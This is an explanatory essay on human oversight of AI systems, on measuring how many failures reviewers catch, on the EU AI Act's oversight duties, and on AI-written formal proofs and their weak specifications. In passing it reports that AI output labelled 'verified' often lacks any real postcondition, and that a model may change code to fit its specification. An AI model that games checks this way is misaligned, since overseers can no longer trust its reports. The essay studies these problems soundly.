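Two frameworks from 2026 treat human oversight as a safeguard that needs its own evidence. *VITAL*, which covers AI agents in drug development, requires a team to assess an agent's risk before counting any benefit from human review. The team must consider everything the agent could do if a safeguard failed, including actions outside its normal work. If an agent drafts emails for a person to send, but its password also lets it send them, the team should assess it as an agent that can send emails. The team can then add human review as a safeguard and test whether the review works.

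*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* treats human judgment as one of several ways to accept AI-generated work. An exact automatic check, where one is available, may be better than a reviewer. If the evidence is insufficient, the team must follow a plan it has already agreed, such as rejecting the work or referring it to an authorised expert. The framework also warns that reviewing everything in the same way leaves no record of what anyone checked or what they checked it against.

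Having a second AI review the first may not solve these problems, because both may make the same mistake. The same paper cites research by Kim and colleagues, who found that more than 350 language models made substantially correlated errors. Two models may therefore agree and both be wrong, as could happen with the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested.

A company can measure human oversight by planting known failures in its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch, as long as it removes the missed ones before they cause harm. If reviewers catch 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence range for their true detection rate is roughly 83% to 94%, so they may miss between 6% and 17% of failures. A company that uses this test to decide how much checking it needs should plan for the 17%.

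Planting failures can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help because they make targets seem more common. If a company plants 100 failures in one week, its reviewers may become unusually alert, then relax when the test ends. The company can avoid this by planting failures at a steady rate all year, so that it measures detection under normal working conditions. It should also repeat the measurement when the workload rises or the software becomes more reliable, since either change can lower the detection rate.

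### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending or policing. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

Overseers must be able, as appropriate to the system, to understand what it can and can't do, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and stop it safely. The article specifically requires that they can stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing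 and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers training, support and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

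Article 14 addresses all four steps of oversight, but it sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't explicitly require providers to measure how many failures overseers detect. Its requirement about automation bias may achieve little by itself, since Skitka's students followed most of their aid's bad advice even though they knew it could be wrong. A provider could supply a stop button, a manual and a training course, and its customers' overseers might still miss 40% of failures. The word "effectively" gives regulators a reason to ask for test results, but until they decide how many missed failures are too many, providers will have to set that limit themselves.

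## Whether AI makes proof cheap enough to change the answer

Human overseers miss many failures. Proof can rule some out completely, but for most software it has cost more than the failures themselves. Proving the seL4 kernel correct, for example, took about 20 person-years. If AI can write such proofs in days, developers may be able to prove the correctness of software they have so far only judged good enough.

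AI also brings software that is harder to prove correct, but the debate often fails to separate AI used as a component of a system from AI used to write code. A hospital might install an AI model that suggests diagnoses from X-rays, and nobody can write a complete specification of what that component should answer for every image. A programmer might instead ask an AI to write the code for a drug pump, and the result is ordinary code. A proof that the code never exceeds a set dose is equally good whether a person or an AI wrote it.

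### AI as a component

Kang and Shaw explain why a component like the X-ray model is hard to specify. Developers train a model on examples because they can't state precisely the rule they want. They want its output to be similar enough to the examples, but "similar enough" has no exact definition to prove anything against.

In her 2026 keynote, Shaw argues that the statistical basis of these models limits developers to probabilistic claims. She borrows the phrase "probably approximately correct" from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. In Valiant's theory, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most ε. If the hospital tests its model on 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays and every answer is right, it can be 95% confident that the model errs on fewer than about 1 image in 1,000, so δ is 5% and ε is 0.1%. The claim holds only while new images resemble the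 tested ones, so it may fail when the hospital buys a different scanner.

Shaw also cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the usual method of building safe physical systems. Engineers divide requirements into more and more detailed ones, build parts to meet them, and check each part as they assemble the whole. A trained model has no such detailed requirements for engineers to check it against.

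This argument is sound for the model itself, but developers can still prove things about the code around it. Suppose a model recommends drug doses, and a short program blocks any dose above a limit that a pharmacist has set. Developers can prove that the program will block every dose above the limit, whatever the model recommends. The program will still let through a dose that is below the limit but wrong for the patient. Kang and Shaw recommend such guardrails and point out that engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts.

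### Knowledge that nobody recorded

Shaw's other main objection is that models learn only from what people have recorded, which she calls the "digital shadows" of reality. She illustrates this with a puzzle about an object whose shadow is square from the front, triangular from the side and round from above. A solid block and a folding paper cup can both cast all three shadows, and you can't tell from the shadows that only the cup holds water.

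As evidence, she describes several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture that used AI to work out a program's design from its code. The tools mostly recovered the modules and their dependencies, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions that had led to that structure. She also cites Ford, which lost important knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI and is now trying to rehire senior engineers.

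People have the same difficulty when nobody tells them what they need to know. The programmers of the overheating reactor didn't know what the engineers meant by "controlled variables". An AI agent can ask questions, as those programmers could have, and a company can write down the reasons for its decisions. Some knowledge will still be missing, because people often don't realise they have it. Such gaps matter most when someone turns a need into a specification, and much less when an AI has to prove that code meets the specification, because everything the proof needs should already be written down.

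Some claims about AI's abilities have become outdated faster. In October 2024 Kang and Shaw expected AI to help mainly with routine programming, and advised developers to treat its output as "suggestions for review". They gave the example of a developer whose AI tool usually proposed a line or two at a time. He accepted half of its suggestions unchanged, edited another 20%, and found the other 30% useless. By 2026 AI agents were working for days with little human direction. In July 2026 Shaw still judged AI more successful at routine engineering than at innovative engineering. But the mathematical results of that autumn are hard to call routine.

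### Fermat in 11 days

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days in Lean, a proof assistant. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

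The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to do the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In October the company Axiom Math went further by formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments that someone had to resolve. Formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, only one step in the classification, had taken 15 people six years, Han Yangmei (2026) reported in *China Science Daily*.

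These proofs were cheap for their size, but not by the standards of ordinary software. The Fermat agents produced about six billion tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models write, which would cost $150,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million. Smaller projects need much less. In three days, Anthropic's researchers formalised a well-known theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, using three personal subscriptions.

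Working in mathematics also helped the agents, because they had published proofs to follow and knew exactly what they had to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and hasn't changed since about 1637, while a payroll program may have hundreds of rules that change every year.

### Proofs about programs

Results for software were mixed in 2025 but improved quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI models on thousands of formal specifications. The models had to write code that met each specification and prove that it did. The tasks were in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus find many steps of a proof automatically, and Verus works on programs in Rust, a widely used language. In Lean, the model has to supply more of the proof itself. Each model had five attempts at most of the tasks.

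| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Verus was harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must account for numbers too big for the machine to store, the problem Hoare illustrated with his toy computer. On an older set of tasks, which only required the models to verify existing Dafny programs, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for one model and 96% for all the models combined. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

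The next year *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on problems from programming competitions. The strongest wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, an acceptable specification for 57% and a proof for 14%, but all three for only 6.8%. To produce a proof, a model had to add loop invariants and other annotations until the verifier, Verus, accepted the code. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a new verifier that researchers had built by October to address the difficulty of producing proofs, so the 14% from May is a poor guide to what AI tools can do now.

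In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for proving that programs work when several threads share memory. A lemma is a small theorem that helps to prove a larger one. They then asked a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to write new proofs without access to the internet or the originals. When the proof assistant rejected an attempt, their program showed the agent the line where it had failed and what remained to be proved. The agent could retry up to 30 times.

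The agent proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt. This took about 380 hours of the model's time, or just over five minutes per lemma, and the researchers ran the agent on a subscription. An expert averaging an hour per lemma would need more than two years. The agent also proved all 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard libraries, and 72 that nobody had yet proved in Lean.

But people had already written the definitions and lemmas, and choosing useful lemmas is a large part of constructing a proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of only 1.88% for the same model when it had one try at writing the specification, code and proof for *VeriContest* problems from the website LeetCode. The tasks differ too much to isolate the cause of the gap, but retries, precise feedback and human-written statements probably all helped with Iris.

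Software also changes after someone has proved it correct. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), which tests an AI prover on seL4, notes that changes to the kernel create new things to prove and require continuing human work. Checking can also be slow. A single step in one part of the seL4 proof takes more than a minute, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). An agent that had to try 100 such steps would wait more than 100 minutes.

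### Kleppmann's prediction

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Martin Kleppmann argued that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Verification had stayed rare, he wrote, because for most systems bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. Users also often bear the cost of bugs, so developers have less reason to pay for proof. He expected AI to make proofs far cheaper and probably to automate them fully within a few years.

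He also thought AI would increase the need for proof. People who generate large amounts of code would have to review it all, and he would rather have the AI prove that its code is correct. An AI's mistakes in writing a proof do little harm, because the proof checker rejects a bad proof and the AI tries again. He compared this to using a compiler, whose machine code programmers no longer read.

The Iris result supports his forecast about automation, at least where people have already stated what to prove. His trust in the checker needs a small qualification, because in September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that a function for cutting up text had two conflicting definitions. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition gave an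 empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole text. The fake proof used both results to show that an empty string was not empty, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

The flaw was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The fake proof worked only because it also relied on the compiler, which Lean listed as an extra assumption. Anthropic's Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't depend on that assumption. Lean's developers fixed the conflict within five days. Kleppmann's argument still holds, as long as whoever accepts a proof also checks its list of assumptions.

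He accepted that the difficulty would move to the specification, since someone must still decide whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. He thought AI could help write specifications too, and called the danger of mistranslation "a manageable risk". Several studies have since measured that risk.

### Specifications that ask for too little

Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to simple programming problems in Dafny, using a method other researchers published in 2025. On one set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs as verified. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a Hoare triple that states what must be true when a program finishes. Dafny had checked properties such as whether these programs would end, but it had no statement of the right answer to check their results against. Only 1.9% had a postcondition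 that referred to a separately defined specification.

Most of these programs were correct, since about 93% of all attempts passed the benchmark's tests, but the label "verified" was almost no evidence of that. The published method explains much of the result, because the example it gave the model also lacked a postcondition. A program can also fail the 1.9% test even if it has a good postcondition of its own.

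A postcondition can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, with a specification that accepts any non-negative number. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification. Their own method requires each verified part of a program to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification. With this method, 11% of the fully verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. Faults in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures. But of 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests for *VeriContest*, only 41% passed all of its checks, which include whether the specification rejects wrong answers.

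Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful results by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) has a separate category for specifications that are wrong because they follow the code. If a report program counts some records twice, an AI that bases its specification on the code may specify the double counting. The proof will then succeed because the specification contains the same bug. *Spec-Harness* (2026) warns that existing methods don't check for the reverse problem, in which a model changes the code to fit its specification.

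Some measurements may make AI look worse than it is. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a proof can fail because the specification is wrong, or because the prover is too weak even though the specification is right. Researchers who count every failed proof against the specification will therefore underestimate the model that wrote it.

Running a specification against examples is a more direct check. A good specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and people can test both before anyone writes the program. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes TiCoder, a tool that lets users approve or reject examples one at a time. For a sorting program, an example might pair the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty list as the output. A user who rejects that output exposes a gap in any specification that accepts it, without reading any logic.

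These examples help because experts miss gaps too. *Intent Formalization* describes a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" but that automated checks showed to be incomplete. The paper also stresses that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is right. If AI-written proofs replace code review, people will still have to review specifications with the same limited attention, but they will have less to read, since a specification is often much shorter than the code and proof together.

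### Software made from prompts

Vernacular developers like Frieda, the office worker with the budget spreadsheet, can now also describe what they want in ordinary language and let an AI write the program. Kang and Shaw expected such prompts to become the main way of writing software, and noted that there would rarely be a formal statement of what the developer intended. In a study of Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It wanted to know, among other things, whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

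Shaw worries that going straight from a prompt to a program skips the step of showing that the specification matches the requirement. Suppose Frieda asks for a tool that adds up her department's spending. She may not mention that some projects belong to two departments, because everyone in her office knows how to divide them. The AI has to choose a rule, and she may never learn which one it chose. She can still look at the totals, as she did with her spreadsheet, but she no longer builds the calculation a little at a time, so she has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

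Shaw accepts that this way of working seems fine for prototypes, but she objects when people treat a prototype as an early version of the product. She remarks that aircraft designers used to test balsa-wood models in wind tunnels, but nobody ever attached engines to a model and called it a product. A prototype built by prompting can become a product without anyone deciding that it should. Frieda's colleagues may start using her tool, and eventually the finance department may rely on its totals.

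Easier proof could help such developers in two ways. Almost no program should crash, read files it has no permission to read, or send data to strangers. A company that makes coding tools could specify these properties once and have its AI prove them for every user. Other properties depend on the user's own rules, which the tool could ask about, as TiCoder does. For example, it could ask Frieda whether a $3,000 project shared by two departments should add $1,500 or $3,000 to her total. She could answer easily, but only if the tool generated the question.

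### What a tenfold fall in cost would do

The earlier arithmetic can show how far cheaper proof would move the line between software that is good enough and software that developers should prove. Suppose people will use a program a million times, and without proof it would fail once in 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times in all. To keep the sum simple, assume that a proof would prevent all these failures and that a failure costs nothing if someone catches it. If a proof costs K, the chance of a catch is d and an uncaught failure costs C, the proof pays for itself when

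1,000 × (1 − d) × C > K

The table gives the loss per failure above which a proof is worth buying. The numbers are illustrations.

| Chance that someone stops a failure | Proof costs $100,000 | Proof costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $10 |
| 90% | $1,000 | $100 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

If proof becomes ten times cheaper, the threshold for using it, measured as the loss per failure, also falls tenfold. A program whose overseer catches 90% of failures is then worth proving at the same loss per failure as an unsupervised program was before. Ten times as many uses would also lower the threshold tenfold.

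But AI may make the proof cheaper without making the specification cheaper. Suppose $20,000 of the original $100,000 pays people to work out what the program should do and check that the specification says so. If AI cuts only the other $80,000 tenfold, the total falls to $28,000, and the thresholds fall by a factor of about 3.6. Even if proofs were free, the thresholds would fall only fivefold. Upkeep limits the savings in a similar way if people must revise the specification every time the rules change.

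The thresholds also assume that a proof prevents every failure and that AI makes only proof cheaper. Both assumptions favour proof. If half the failures come from a wrong specification or a false belief about the world, a proof prevents only the other half, and every threshold doubles. If AI-written tests reduced the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 at little cost, a proof would have a tenth as many failures left to prevent, which would cancel the effect of a tenfold fall in the cost of proof.

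The first programs to become worth proving correct will probably be those with clear rules, many uses and errors that people rarely notice. Calculations of prices, taxes and pensions fit this description, and so do Seemann's management reports. Proof would do much less for an app that lists cinema times, because a wrong time does little harm and usually comes from wrong data.

Nobody yet has the figures to say how much software was too expensive to prove correct before AI but is worth proving now. Most published results cover short exercises or libraries in which people had already stated what to prove. Companies could record the full cost of proving ordinary business programs, including the hours people spend writing specifications and keeping the proofs up to date.

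To compare proof with testing fairly, researchers could then choose a few hundred similar programs, have developers prove half of them correct, spend the same money on testing the rest, and count the serious failures over a year. If 20% of the tested programs and 10% of the proved ones failed, a study with about 200 programs in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

They also need to know how often people notice a bad specification. Researchers could plant errors in specifications, then ask some people to read the formal text and others to approve or reject examples. Frieda could reasonably rely on a proof of her budget tool if people caught 95% of the errors by reviewing examples, but she should keep checking the totals if they caught half.
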